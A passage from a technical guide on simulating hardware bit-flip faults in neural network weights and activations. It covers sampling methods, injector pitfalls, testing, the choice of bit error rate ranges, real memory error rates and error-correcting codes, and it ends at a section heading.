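XOR (exclusive-or) flips the bits of the first number wherever the second number has a 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The number 2<sup>b</sup> has a single 1, at bit b, so XOR with it flips only that bit. The 8-bit weight in the earlier example is stored as the integer 20, or 00010100. XOR with 10000000 gives 10010100, which is −108 in two's complement and represents the −0.84375 in the earlier table.

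For FP32 weights, Bhaduri and colleagues reinterpret the 32 bits as an integer, apply XOR, and reinterpret the result as a floating-point number. Converting the weight to an integer instead would change the bits before the flip. For example, 0.15625 would become 0, and flipping a bit in that 0 would not reproduce a flip in the stored weight.

Activations exist only while the network runs, so the injector usually reaches them through a hook. This is a function that PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, calls when a layer finishes its computation. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) uses hooks to change a layer's output before the next layer receives it. Weights need no hook because their values are known before the run.

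### Independent flips or a fixed number

The most direct way to apply a bit error rate p is to draw one random number per bit and flip the bit with probability p. The number of flips then varies between trials, following a binomial distribution with mean Np and standard deviation √(Np(1 − p)), where N is the number of bits. The table applies these formulas to the 176.8 million weight bits of ViT-Tiny.

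| BER | Expected flips | Standard deviation | Chance of no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 0.18 | 0.42 | 84% |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> | 1.8 | 1.3 | 17% |
| 10<sup>−7</sup> | 17.7 | 4.2 | almost 0 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 176.8 | 13.3 | almost 0 |

Some injectors flip the same number of bits in every trial instead. At a BER of 10<sup>−6</sup> this makes little difference, since the count varies by about 7.5%. At 10<sup>−8</sup>, one trial in six should have no errors and some should have four or five, but an injector that always flips two bits never produces these trials.

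A fixed count is better for measuring how many faults a network can tolerate. In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025) choose a set number of bits across the whole network before each pass and raise that number step by step. They convert it to a fault rate by dividing by the number of vulnerable bits in one pass. These include inputs, accumulators and outputs as well as weights, so the rate is not directly comparable with a BER for weights alone.

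*MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a shortcut that multiplies the number of values by the BER and rounds the result to a whole number of faults. This was much faster than testing every bit, but the rounding could make the accuracy curve jump at low rates. The problem is worse if the program rounds separately for each tensor. The largest tensor in ViT-Tiny has 147,456 weights, or about 4.7 million bits. At a BER of 10<sup>−7</sup> it should receive 0.47 flips on average, which rounds to 0. Every other tensor also rounds to 0, so the network gets no flips when it should get about 18.

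Drawing the count at random avoids this with almost no extra computation. The program draws the count K from the binomial distribution, then picks K positions, with every set of K positions equally likely. The result has the same distribution as testing each bit separately, but at a BER of 10<sup>−6</sup> it takes about 177 random positions per trial instead of 176.8 million random numbers. Huang and colleagues draw the count from a Poisson distribution, which is nearly identical to the binomial when p is small, and their results matched those of bit-by-bit sampling.

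The bit positions to flip must all be different, because flipping a bit twice restores it. Repeats are rare at low rates. At a BER of 1%, an injector that allows repeats would have an effective rate of about 0.99%.

### One random number per bit

A sweep can draw fresh error patterns at every bit error rate (BER) or keep the existing flips and add more as the rate rises. Stutz and colleagues take the second approach in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*. They give every bit its own random number u, uniform between 0 and 1, and flip the bit if u is at most the BER p, so the errors at one rate are a subset of those at any higher rate. For example, a bit with u = 0.0004 is intact at a BER of 0.01% but flipped at 0.05% and every higher rate.

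This nested scheme imitates a real chip, on which more cells fail as the voltage falls. Stutz and colleagues simulate 50 such chips. Nesting also makes curves easier to read, because with fresh patterns at each BER, accuracy can appear to recover at a higher BER only because the new patterns happened to do less damage. A smooth nested curve can still mislead, because all its points depend on the same set of patterns, and an unlucky set lowers the whole curve without making it look noisy.

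Adding flips can raise accuracy, even in a nested pattern. A network that the team trained on one fixed pattern at a BER of 2.5% had a classification error of 7.87% under that pattern. At 1%, with a subset of the same flips, the error rose to 14.14% because the network had adapted to errors that were now missing. A higher error at a lower BER therefore does not prove that the injector has a bug.

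Storing a random number for every bit takes a lot of memory. Stutz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 5.5 million 8-bit weights, so one simulated chip needs 44 million numbers, or 176 megabytes at 32 bits each. An exactly equivalent method uses less memory by storing only the bits that flip at the highest BER in the sweep, p<sub>max</sub>. The program draws the number of these bits from a binomial distribution, picks their positions at random, and gives each position a random number between 0 and p<sub>max</sub>. At any lower p, it flips only the positions whose number is at most p. For ViT-Tiny and a p<sub>max</sub> of 10<sup>−4</sup>, the program stores about 17,700 positions.

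Many generators of 32-bit random numbers return multiples of 2<sup>−24</sup>, about 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, including exactly 0. If the injector flips a bit whenever u is at most p, it will still flip about 10 of ViT-Tiny's bits at a BER of zero. Testing whether u is strictly less than p fixes this case, but any p between 0 and 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> still acts as if it were 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. Low rates therefore need random numbers in 64-bit precision or the binomial method.

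### Sharing patterns between models

Stutz and colleagues fix their 50 chips once, with recorded seeds, and reuse them for every model. This makes comparisons between models more precise because much of the variation between trials comes from where the flips land. For example, a pattern that flips a high bit in a sensitive layer is likely to lower the accuracy of both models being compared. Much of this shared variation cancels in the difference between their accuracies, so fewer trials can separate them.

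The cancellation depends on the two models having the same tensors, number format and bit order. If one model has an extra layer near the input, bit number 12 million may belong to a different layer in each, and sharing fault patterns no longer helps. Recording each fault by tensor name, element and bit keeps the matching parts aligned when only a few layers differ. Gräfe and colleagues built their tool, PyTorchALFI, around this kind of reuse. It draws all the faults before the run, saves them in a file, and can apply them to both the original network and a protected version.

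The fault patterns used for the final measurement should be separate from those used to tune a protection method. A designer who adjusts a method until it does well on 50 particular patterns may be fitting it to those patterns.

### Giving every bit the same chance

Choosing a tensor at random and then an element within it gives small tensors far too many faults. Bhaduri and colleagues chose SENTRY's flips this way. Assuming the standard layout in timm, the model library they used, ViT-Tiny has 152 parameter tensors. Its final normalization layer has two of them, with 192 parameters each, so these 384 parameters would receive an average of 2 out of every 152 faults.

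Picking the tensor first sends 2/152, or 1.32%, of the flips to this layer. If every bit were equally likely to be flipped, the layer's share would be 384/5,526,346, or 0.0069%. The layer therefore receives about 190 times as many flips as it should, or about 218 instead of about one in a campaign of 16,538 flips.

This layer had a failure rate of 11.11%, the highest of any, so oversampling it raises the network's estimated failure rate. Weighting it correctly would lower the overall estimate only from 2.93% to about 2.82%, well within the stated margin of error. But 100 of the 152 tensors are short lists of biases or normalization parameters, which together hold about 0.55% of the parameters and receive about 66% of the flips. SENTRY's published results give separate failure rates for only some of the normalization layers and for none of the biases, so the total error is unknown and could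 be larger, in either direction. Running more trials would not remove it, because the extra flips would be distributed in the same way.

The simplest remedy is to number all N exposed bits and draw from that list, as the outline above does. An injector that must pick a layer first can give layer i the probability

F<sub>i</sub> = (number of elements in layer i) / (number of elements in all layers),

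which PyTorchALFI offers as an option. If some layers use 8-bit and others 32-bit numbers, the formula should count bits instead of elements.

An analyst can also correct the results of a finished campaign if its log records where each fault landed. The analyst computes each tensor's failure rate and averages the rates, weighted by each tensor's share of the bits. Bires and colleagues used a similar weighting, but grouped faults by the size of the corrupted value instead of by tensor. Two sampling methods had given them different failure rates for some layers of a vision transformer. When they reweighted one method's results by how often each range of values occurs, the two sets of estimates matched.

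### Infinite and undefined outputs

In FP32, an exponent field of all ones marks an infinity or a "not a number" value (NaN), the result of an undefined operation such as subtracting infinity from infinity. A single flip can create either one directly. Flipping bit 30 of the number 1, whose exponent field is 01111111, turns it into infinity, and the same flip turns any number between 1 and 2 into NaN. Normalization layers are especially exposed because their scale parameters usually start training at exactly 1 and often stay near it.

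NaNs can distort the accuracy without causing an error message. The program predicts the class with the highest score, but NumPy's `argmax` returns the position of the first NaN if there is one. If all ten scores are NaN, the program always predicts the first class, which is correct for 10% of CIFAR-10 images, so a network with no usable output appears to perform at chance.

The injector should therefore check for infinities and NaNs before it picks the highest score, and count those images as wrong. Accuracy can then fall below chance, even to zero, so the campaign report should state this rule and give the number of such outputs separately. Bhaduri and colleagues report their 98 cases separately, and PyTorchALFI logs infinities and NaNs for each run. The separate count is useful because a device can detect a NaN with a simple check, whereas an ordinary wrong answer gives no warning.

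### Values the injector can miss or misread

Many experiments on quantized networks imitate integer arithmetic in floating point. The program rounds each value to an integer, then multiplies it by the step size to turn it back into a floating-point number. Vinck and colleagues flip bits between the rounding and the multiplication, while the value is still an integer. Flipping bits after the multiplication would corrupt an FP32 exponent that the real device does not have.

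The integer format also has to match the device. Stutz and colleagues trained two 8-bit CIFAR-10 networks, one stored as signed integers and the other as unsigned. Their clean errors were almost the same, at 4.36% and 4.42%, but at a BER of 0.5% the signed network's error averaged 40.78% and the unsigned network's 17.00%. When the researchers tested weights of fewer than 8 bits, they still stored each in an 8-bit integer but blocked flips in the unused high bits. Otherwise, half of the flips in a 4-bit network would hit bits that do not exist on the device.

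An injector can also miss some of the values in batch normalization, a common layer type that rescales values using averages from training. PyTorch classes the layer's scale and shift as parameters but keeps its running mean and variance as "buffers". An injector that loops over parameters skips the buffers, although the device may store them in the same memory as the parameters. If deployment software merges these layers into the neighbouring weights, the injector should inject faults into the merged network instead.

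Forgetting to switch the network to inference mode can make it look much more robust than it is. In training mode, batch normalization computes fresh averages from the test images, which partly compensates for the faults. At a BER of 0.5%, Stutz and colleagues measured an error of 52.52% with the stored averages and 9.63% with fresh ones. Training mode also overwrites the stored averages on every pass, so damage from one trial can carry over into the next even if the program restores every weight.

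### Restoring the network and recording seeds

If the injector does not fully undo the faults after each trial, they accumulate and accuracy drifts downward over the campaign. If it undid none of them, the tenth trial at a nominal BER of 10<sup>−6</sup> would have an effective BER of about 10<sup>−5</sup>. A plot of accuracy against trial number can reveal the drift.

Applying XOR a second time at the same positions undoes the flips exactly if nothing else has changed. Copying the original tensors beforehand is safer. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) describes an injector that saves the original tensors and the functions it replaces, then restores both after each evaluation. The injector uses a context manager, a Python construct that can run clean-up code even if the evaluation crashes.

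Restoring only the damaged tensor after each trial saves time. Bhaduri and colleagues reloaded the whole ViT-Tiny model each time, and a trial took about 10 seconds. On the larger ViT-Small, they restored one tensor and kept the images in memory, and a trial took 1.9 seconds. They also cut the number of images from 1,000 to 128, so these times do not show how much time restoring a single tensor saved by itself.

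The random seed determines the fault patterns. A common mistake is to reset it before every trial, which gives all trials the same pattern and makes their results look perfectly consistent. Another is to start several parallel processes from the same seed, so that they duplicate one another's work. Each trial should have its own recorded seed, used in a generator reserved for fault injection. The flipped positions are also worth saving, because the same seed may produce different numbers with a new library version or on a different processor.

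### What current tools can inject

For a BER sweep on stored weights, writing the loop directly is often easiest. Existing tools are more useful for activations, detailed logs and hardware-specific faults. Mahmoud's *PyTorchFI* is an early open-source tool that changes weights or activations while a network runs. Gräfe and colleagues built PyTorchALFI on top of it. The newer *GoldenTransformer* (2025) works with models from Hugging Face, a popular model library.

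| Tool | What it can inject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorchFI | Changes to weights and activations, including user-defined errors | No built-in BER mode in Huang and colleagues' 2023 comparison |
| PyTorchALFI | Bit flips or random values in weights or activations, from saved fault lists | Convolutional and fully connected layers only, unless the user adds others |
| MRFI | Flips, stuck-at-0 faults and noise in weights and activations, at a BER or a fixed count, in floating-point or quantized values | Does not model how a particular chip moves data |
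| GoldenTransformer | Weight bit flips, activation noise and clamping, attention faults | Its "severity" setting has a different meaning for different faults |
| TreeFI | Single FP32 flips in weights and activations | One flip per run, so no BER sweeps |
| ENFOR-SA | Brief faults inside a simulated systolic array | Needs the chip's design files |

A tool's default settings can determine the result. PyTorchALFI's default layer types exclude normalization layers, but the most fragile layer in ViT-Tiny was a normalization layer.

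Speed is rarely a reason to avoid these tools. Huang and colleagues measured MRFI's run time on a GPU as 87.94 seconds with a single fault and 86.83 seconds without one. They also compared MRFI with Saca-FI, which simulates an accelerator in more detail, and found similar trends across bit positions and numbers of faults. This supports MRFI's ranking of bit positions, but the two tools' failure rates may still differ.

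Faults in arithmetic may still need custom code. Xie, Wan and colleagues (*CREATE*, 2026) study errors in a robot's processor running at low voltage. They assume that ECC protects the memory, so they inject errors into the computation. To find realistic error patterns, they designed a systolic array with 8-bit multipliers and 24-bit accumulators. An injector for that array has to flip bits in 24-bit totals, so one that treats PyTorch's output as a 32-bit number would choose from the wrong set of bits.

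### Testing the injector

The first test is a sweep with p set to zero. The program should go through every step, including quantization and drawing an empty fault pattern, and reproduce the clean prediction for every image. Checking only that the accuracy matches is weaker evidence, because two runs can misclassify different images and still have the same accuracy. A mismatched prediction usually means that converting the weights changed them, that the network is in training mode, or that the injector flips bits when it should not.

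The next test uses bit flips with known results. Flipping bit 30 of 0.15625 in FP32 should give about 5.3 × 10<sup>37</sup>, and flipping bit 7 of the 8-bit integer 20 should give −108. These two cases catch most errors in bit numbering and conversion.

To test the bit error rate, the program compares the stored bits before and after injection and counts the differences. It should not use the injector's log, which may repeat the injector's mistake. For ViT-Tiny at a BER of 10<sup>−6</sup>, the average number of flips over 100 trials should fall within about 2.6 of the expected 176.8 in 95% of cases. It is also worth checking the expected number by hand. A table in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* lists 43,987 expected flips at 0.01% for the CIFAR-10 network. Multiplying the network's 5,498,378 weights by 8 bits and by that rate gives about 4,399, so the printed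 number is the one for a rate of 0.1%.

The test should also count flips by tensor and bit position, because the total can be correct even when the flips are distributed wrongly. Over those 100 trials, ViT-Tiny's final normalization layer should receive about one flip. An injector that first picks a tensor at random and then a bit within it would put about 233 flips in that layer without changing the total.

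The last test checks that the program restores the network after every trial. The program should compare the raw bits of all weights and buffers with the saved copy, because comparing them as numbers can give the wrong result. A NaN never equals itself, so a correctly restored NaN would look like an error, while 0 and −0 count as equal although their sign bits differ. Repeating the clean run at the end of the campaign detects leftover changes outside the stored values, such as a hook that the program did not remove.

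## Choosing the range of bit error rates

A sweep is informative only if its bit error rates (BERs) cover the collapse region, the range over which accuracy falls from near its clean value to chance. For some networks this region lies near one flip in ten million bits, and for others near one in ten. An ordinary floating-point network would be at chance accuracy at every point in a sweep from 1% to 10%. The designer can often estimate the region before running any trials, but first has to decide which bits the rate refers to.

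### What the rate is a fraction of

A BER is the number of flipped bits divided by the number of bits that could have flipped, but researchers differ on which bits to include in the second number. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* counts stored weight bits, and a flipped bit stays wrong for every test image. *VeSGA* (2026), a hardware design that classifies graphs with long vectors of bits instead of a neural network, includes flips that occur when the chip reads a vector. Other studies count computed bits. *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (2023) divides the flips by the "total number of bits of operations in the model", and Xie and colleagues flip bits in the outputs of matrix products.

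The choice can greatly change the number of errors. The table uses a single BER, 10<sup>−8</sup>, for ViT-Tiny and assumes 32-bit values and the standard input size, for which the network processes 197 positions per image.

| Bits counted | Number of bits | Expected flips |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | 176.8 million | 1.8, the same for all images |
| Weight bits read, once per image | 176.8 million | 1.8 new ones per image |
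| Weight bits read, once per position | about 35 billion | about 350 per image |
| Outputs of matrix products | about 191 million | 1.9 per image |
| Every intermediate sum in those products | about 40 billion | about 400 per image |

Two campaigns at the same nominal bit error rate (BER) can differ by a factor of more than 200 in errors per image. Even when the errors per image nearly match, the total number of flips can differ widely. Over 1,000 test images, a campaign on stored weights has about two flips in total, while one on matrix outputs has about 1,900. Readers can interpret a BER only if they also know the number of exposed bits and how long each flip lasts.

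Some rates in the literature are not BERs. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), p is the probability that a block of four values becomes zero, so a p of 0.2 is not a BER of 20%. The study uses seventeen settings of p between 0 and 0.2.

### From expected flips to expected failures

With B exposed bits, the average trial has pB flips. The chance that none flips is (1 − p)<sup>B</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−pB</sup> when p is small, so the chance of at least one flip is

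1 − e<sup>−pB</sup>.

Most flips in a floating-point network do no harm. If a single-fault campaign has measured the failure rate f, the expected number of critical flips, those that would cause a failure on their own, is pBf. By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one critical flip is approximately

1 − e<sup>−pBf</sup>.

This chance reaches one half when pBf equals ln 2, or about 0.693. For ViT-Tiny, B is 176.8 million and f is about 2.93%, the rate from the SENTRY campaign described earlier. Half of the trials should therefore contain a critical flip at a BER of 1.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, or an average of about 24 flips per trial.

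| BER | Expected flips | Chance of at least one critical flip |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 0.18 | 0.5% |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> | 1.8 | 5% |
| 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 5.3 | 14% |
| 10<sup>−7</sup> | 17.7 | 40% |
| 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 53 | 79% |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 177 | 99.4% |

The chance rises from 5% to 95% as the BER increases by a factor of 58. This factor is the same for every network that the formula fits, because changing B or f only shifts the curve along a logarithmic BER axis. When single flips cause the failures, the collapse region should therefore span slightly less than two orders of magnitude in BER.

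The estimate is only as accurate as f, which depends heavily on which bits the injector may flip. If it cannot flip bit 30, the highest exponent bit, f for ViT-Tiny drops to roughly 0.127% and the halfway point rises to about 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. Baradaran and colleagues attribute the abrupt drops in their accuracy curves mainly to changes in one or a few exponent bits, although their injector never flips bit 30. If it could, the same networks' accuracy would probably collapse at lower bit error rates.

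### Why the formula fails for 8-bit weights

In an 8-bit network, one flip can move a weight by at most half its range, so f is often close to zero. If f is zero, the formula gives a failure probability of zero at any BER, yet these networks do fail. At a BER of 0.5%, about 220,000 bits flip in the signed 8-bit CIFAR-10 network from *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, and its accuracy falls by about 36 points. On average, each flip lowers accuracy by less than 0.0002 points, which is far too little for a single-fault campaign to detect.

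Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive how such errors add up. A neuron multiplies its inputs x<sub>i</sub> by weights w<sub>i</sub> and sums the products. If each weight is an m-bit signed integer and every bit flips with probability p, the expected squared error of the sum is

p(1 − p) × (4<sup>m</sup> − 1)/3 × Σx<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup> + p<sup>2</sup> × (Σx<sub>i</sub>(1 + 2w<sub>i</sub>))<sup>2</sup>.

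The first term is random scatter. Its middle factor is the sum of the squares of the place values 1, 2, 4 and so on, which is 21,845 for 8-bit weights. The highest bit contributes 16,384 of that, or three quarters. The second term is a systematic shift because flips pull weights towards zero on average. It is usually small at low rates because it depends on p<sup>2</sup>.

Bit flips in a single 8-bit weight cause errors with a standard deviation of about 4.7 quantization steps at a BER of 0.1% and 14.7 steps at 1%. If a layer's weights are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20 steps and are unrelated to the inputs, the errors in its weighted sums have a tenth of the variance of the correct sums at a BER of about 0.18%, and equal variance at about 1.8%. A network with many layers can fail at a lower BER because each layer adds its own errors.

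In this calculation, adding inputs increases the correct sum and the scatter together, so the collapse point depends mainly on p and not on the total number of flips. In a floating-point network, by contrast, doubling the number of bits while keeping f the same should halve the BER at which the network collapses.

Some 8-bit networks also fail suddenly. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested OPT-125M, a small language model, at a BER of 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> with 500 random seeds. Perplexity stayed near normal in most trials but exceeded 100 in 26 (5.2%). The researchers then replayed individual flips from representative failed trials and found single bits that could reproduce the failure.

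If one such bit caused each of the 26 failures, the formula implies about 178 critical bits, since −ln(1 − 0.052) / 0.0003 ≈ 178. The tested weights contain about 680 million bits in the standard OPT-125M design. A single-fault campaign as large as the first stage of SENTRY, with 16,538 flips, would have about a 0.4% chance of hitting any of the 178. An 8-bit network can therefore decline gradually and also have rare collapses that appear only when a sweep includes many trials.

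### A coarse sweep, then a finer grid

Because these estimates can be wrong, the designer should locate the collapse region by experiment before spending many trials on it.

1. Test p = 0 and then one rate per factor of ten, with a few trials each. For a floating-point network, start where pB is about 0.1, and continue until accuracy reaches chance. For ViT-Tiny, 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> is a reasonable first range.
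2. Find the highest rate at which accuracy is still near its clean value and the lowest at which it is near chance.
3. Between those two rates, test four rates per factor of ten, such as 1, 1.8, 3.2 and 5.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. These rates need more trials than the others because results vary most in the collapse region.
4. Keep at least two rates on each plateau, where accuracy is level near its clean value or near chance.

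Equal ratios between rates work better than equal differences. If a ViT-Tiny sweep went from 0 to 10<sup>−6</sup> in steps of 10<sup>−7</sup>, 40% of trials at the first nonzero rate would already contain a critical flip, and the sweep would miss the start of the decline in accuracy. Equal ratios also suit experiments on memory voltage. The BER rises exponentially as the voltage falls, so equal voltage steps produce roughly equal ratios between BERs.

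The plateaus show whether the sweep covers the whole decline. If accuracy at the lowest nonzero rate is already below its clean value, the sweep started too high. At the high end, Vinck and colleagues raised the number of faults until accuracy levelled off at 10%, the chance level for their ten-class tasks. If accuracy levels off at a level other than chance, the designer should check how the program scores undefined outputs and whether the network gives the same answer for every image.

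Two sweeps with a gap between their ranges can miss the rates at which accuracy collapses. Bacellar and colleagues cover bit error rates from 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> for routine hardware faults and from 0.01 to 1 for catastrophic ones. In the second range, their floating-point convolutional networks are already at chance at the first nonzero rate, 0.01, so that sweep shows only that these networks collapse somewhere below 0.01.

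The spacing also limits how precisely a threshold can be read from the curve. With four rates per factor of ten, the BER at which accuracy first falls by one point is known only to within a factor of about 1.8, unless the designer interpolates or tests more rates nearby.

### Collapse points by number format

If f has not been measured, published collapse points can suggest where to start. Bacellar and colleagues compared number formats on small networks, with about 100 trials per rate, for four tasks: handwritten digits and clothing (both 28-by-28-pixel images), spoken keywords, and faulty-machine sounds. They also tested networks made of lookup tables, in which each unit uses a few input bits as an address and returns the bit stored there. A flipped bit in a table affects the output only for inputs that lead to its address.

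The table combines their results with a calculation of the expected flips in each version of the handwritten-digit network.

| Format | Behaviour across the tasks | Bits in the digit network | Expected flips at the stated BER |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | At chance near 10<sup>−5</sup> | 6.5 million | 65 |
| FP16 | At chance near 10<sup>−5</sup> | 3.3 million | 33 |
| Binary (1-bit weights) | Usable up to about 10<sup>−3</sup> | 205,000 | 205 |
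| Lookup tables | About 2 points lost at 0.1 | 49,000 | 4,900 |

Integer formats stayed accurate at higher bit error rates (BERs) than floating-point formats. The lookup networks lost about 8 points of accuracy at a BER of 0.2 and fell to chance only at 0.5, where every stored bit is as likely to be wrong as right.

The floating-point figure is the rate at which accuracy reaches chance, while the binary figure is a rate at which accuracy is still usable, so the gap at matching stages of the decline is more than a factor of 100. The gap is much smaller in numbers of flips, because the binary network stores one bit per weight instead of 32. The binary digit network withstands only about three times as many flips as it takes to reduce the FP32 version to chance. The BER matters when the memory's voltage sets the error rate, while the number of flips measures how much damage the network can tolerate.

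The floating-point figure is also an average over networks of very different sizes. The FP32 networks range from 795 kibibytes for the digits to 14 mebibytes for the keywords, so the same BER flips about 18 times as many bits in the largest as in the smallest.

Network size also matters within a single task. At a BER of 10<sup>−5</sup>, a digit network with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40 points of accuracy, while one with 64 units lost little. Bacellar and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up across more inputs. A simpler contributing cause is that the wider network has 16 times as many bits, so it receives about 260 flips instead of 16.

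If f were 2.93%, as in ViT-Tiny, those 260 flips would almost certainly include a critical one, and accuracy should have fallen close to chance. A 40-point loss fits an f nearer 0.2%, if each critical flip reduces accuracy to chance. One likely reason for the lower f is that many pixels in the digit images are black, and a weight that multiplies zero has no effect. An estimate of a network's collapse region can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten if it uses an f measured on another network.

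The BER at which accuracy collapses varies widely even among networks of the same format, such as binary networks. *Outstanding Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks* (Hirtzlin, Bocquet and colleagues, 2019) describes a binary network whose CIFAR-10 accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 86.9% at a BER of 1%. At 15%, its accuracy was 62.2%, or 81.5% when trained with bit errors. By contrast, the binary convolutional networks that Bacellar and colleagues tested in 2026 fell to chance accuracy at BERs just above 1%.

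Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories*, found that even the precision of the activations matters. They tested BinaryBERT, a language model with binary weights, on a task with two answers, where chance accuracy is 50%. With 4-bit activations, accuracy began to fall above a BER of 5% and was 66% at 10%. With 8-bit activations, it began to fall above 2% and reached chance at 10%. The published range for binary weights therefore runs from about 0.1% to 5%, and a coarse sweep should cover all of it.

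Rates for computed bits vary even more. Xie and colleagues studied a game-playing agent that combines a planner, which divides a task into steps, with a controller, which chooses each action. Task success dropped sharply near a BER of 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> in the planner and 10<sup>−4</sup> in the controller. The planner performs about 52 times as many multiplications per run as the controller, but this difference is too small to explain a 5,000-fold gap. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to a few unusually large activations in the planner, which make its normalization layers fragile, and to the many actions that follow from each plan.

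### Rates that real hardware produces

The designer also needs to know where the intended device falls on the curve. Published measurements and simulations provide some reference points for low-voltage memory. Gao and colleagues used two earlier studies of on-chip memory to justify testing bit error rates up to 10%. *Energy Efficient Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (2026) simulated a standard six-transistor memory cell with random manufacturing variation. Hirtzlin and colleagues measured resistive memory, which stores a bit as a high or low resistance and becomes less reliable when written with weaker pulses.

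| Memory | Condition | BER |
|---|---|---|
| 14 nm on-chip memory, measured | Voltage that saves about 30% of access energy | 1% |
| 28 nm on-chip memory | Voltage that saves 71.6% of dynamic power | 1% |
| On-chip memory, second study | 76% of V<sub>min</sub>, the lowest reliable voltage | above 10% |
| Six-transistor cell, simulated | 1.0 volts | 0.25% |
| Six-transistor cell, simulated | 0.8 volts | 1.5% |
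| Resistive memory, measured in 2019 | Very strong pulses | below 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Resistive memory, measured in 2019 | Strong pulses | 9.7 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Resistive memory, measured in 2019 | Weak pulses, about 1/30 of the energy | 3.3% |

A voltage from one chip does not predict the BER of another. The simulated cell had errors at 1.0 volts, but the board in *VeSGA* gave bit-exact results for all 7,538 graphs at 0.65 volts, the lowest setting of its regulator. The same study simulated random flips at rates up to 10% and found at most a 1.4-point loss of accuracy. This simulation is a useful measure of tolerance, but lowering the voltage at the board's normal clock speed never produced errors, which appeared only when the team raised the clock speed.

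Modelling timing errors in arithmetic circuits also requires more than one value of p. In a simulated 22 nm design, Xie and colleagues found that lowering the voltage causes more errors in the high bits of a sum, because carries take longer to reach them. They used a uniform BER to compare the resilience of different parts of the agent, then switched to separate rates for each bit position to predict behaviour at a given voltage.

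If the memory has error correction, the BER to inject is the one that remains after correction. Suppose a code repairs every 64-bit word with exactly one error and leaves the other words unchanged. For small p, the remaining BER is about 63p<sup>2</sup>, so a raw rate of 10<sup>−4</sup> falls to about 6 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. At a raw rate of 1%, however, *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* puts the chance of two or more errors in a word at 13.5%, and the code reduces the BER only to about 0.5%.

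Under radiation, the BER of stored weights grows with the time since the device last loaded them. If r is the upset rate per bit per day and T is the number of days between reloads, the BER is p ≈ rT while p is small. As a rough example, the proton test of the Trillium chip by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues implies about nine corrupted results a year in orbit. If each came from one flipped bit in ViT-Tiny's weights and the device never reloaded them, the BER after a year would be about 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, and the chance of at least one critical flip would be 23%. Daily reloading would keep the BER below about 1.4 × 10<sup>−10</sup>.

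That calculation is crude, because many strikes would hit something other than the weights and some flips would not corrupt a result. It still suggests that radiation usually produces bit error rates at the far left of the curve. At a BER of 1.4 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, about 98% of ViT-Tiny trials would contain no flip and would only re-test the clean network. A single-fault campaign is more efficient there, since the chance of failure is close to pBf.

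### Sweeps that reach 10% or 20%

Very high bit error rates help find the limit of an error-correcting code. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) protects the high bits of the most fragile layers in 8-bit networks. Its code groups bits into codewords of up to n = 127 bits and repairs up to t errors in each. Random flips at rate p cause about pn errors per codeword, so the code should work well while p is comfortably below t/n. The table gives top-1 accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with only the code's strength varied. Clean accuracy was 82.83%.

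| t | t/n | BER 1% | BER 3% | BER 6% | BER 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1% | 81.53% | 64.30% | 2.61% | 0.05% |
| 8 | 6.3% | 82.31% | 80.95% | 78.41% | 9.17% |
| 12 | 9.4% | 82.09% | 81.03% | 80.73% | 77.30% |

At a BER of 1%, the three codes give almost identical results. The weakest one is distinguishable at 3%, just below its limit, but the other two differ clearly only above 6%. At 8%, the code with t = 8 scores 65.55% and the one with t = 12 scores 80.09%. A protection study should therefore test rates on both sides of t/n, even if no planned device would operate at those rates.

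The strongest code works beyond 9.4% because, in their main experiments, Rahaman and colleagues inject errors only into the protected layers. The code's check bits sit in other layers and so stay free of errors. Each codeword then has only 48 exposed bits, and the code can repair 12 of them, or 25%. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 therefore stays accurate until the BER nears 20%, while the unprotected network is at chance accuracy by 8%.

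The 12% error rate in that ResNet-18 test also covers only the protected layers, which hold 19.3% of the weights, so it amounts to errors in about 2.3% of all the weight bits. When the researchers also injected errors into the layers that hold the check bits, accuracy at the 12% rate was 89.3% instead of 93.06%. The protection still helped greatly, since the unprotected network scored 10.8%, but the second test is closer to a device whose whole memory is unreliable.

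Even that test leaves some values free of faults. Rahaman and colleagues count only weight bits in their fault model, and Gao and colleagues state that the scale factors, which turn stored integers or bits back into real weights, are stored separately and never flip. ResNet-18 has about 4,800 output channels, each with its own scale factor in SANAI's format. If the device kept these in FP32 in the same memory at a BER of 10%, about 480 of them would have a flipped bit 30, and any below 2 in magnitude would become enormous. Instructions and control signals would also need reliable storage. A network that tolerates a BER of 10% in its weights is a candidate for a device that keeps everything else in reliable memory, and the comparison should include the energy used by that second memory.

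## How many random trials each bit error rate needs

Two trials at the same bit error rate can give very different accuracies, because one fault pattern may hit only harmless bits while another hits a sensitive one. An average over a few trials is only an estimate. No single trial count suits a whole sweep, because three trials can be enough where accuracy is still near its clean value, but bit error rates in the middle of the collapse region may need hundreds or thousands.

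### Patterns, images and training runs

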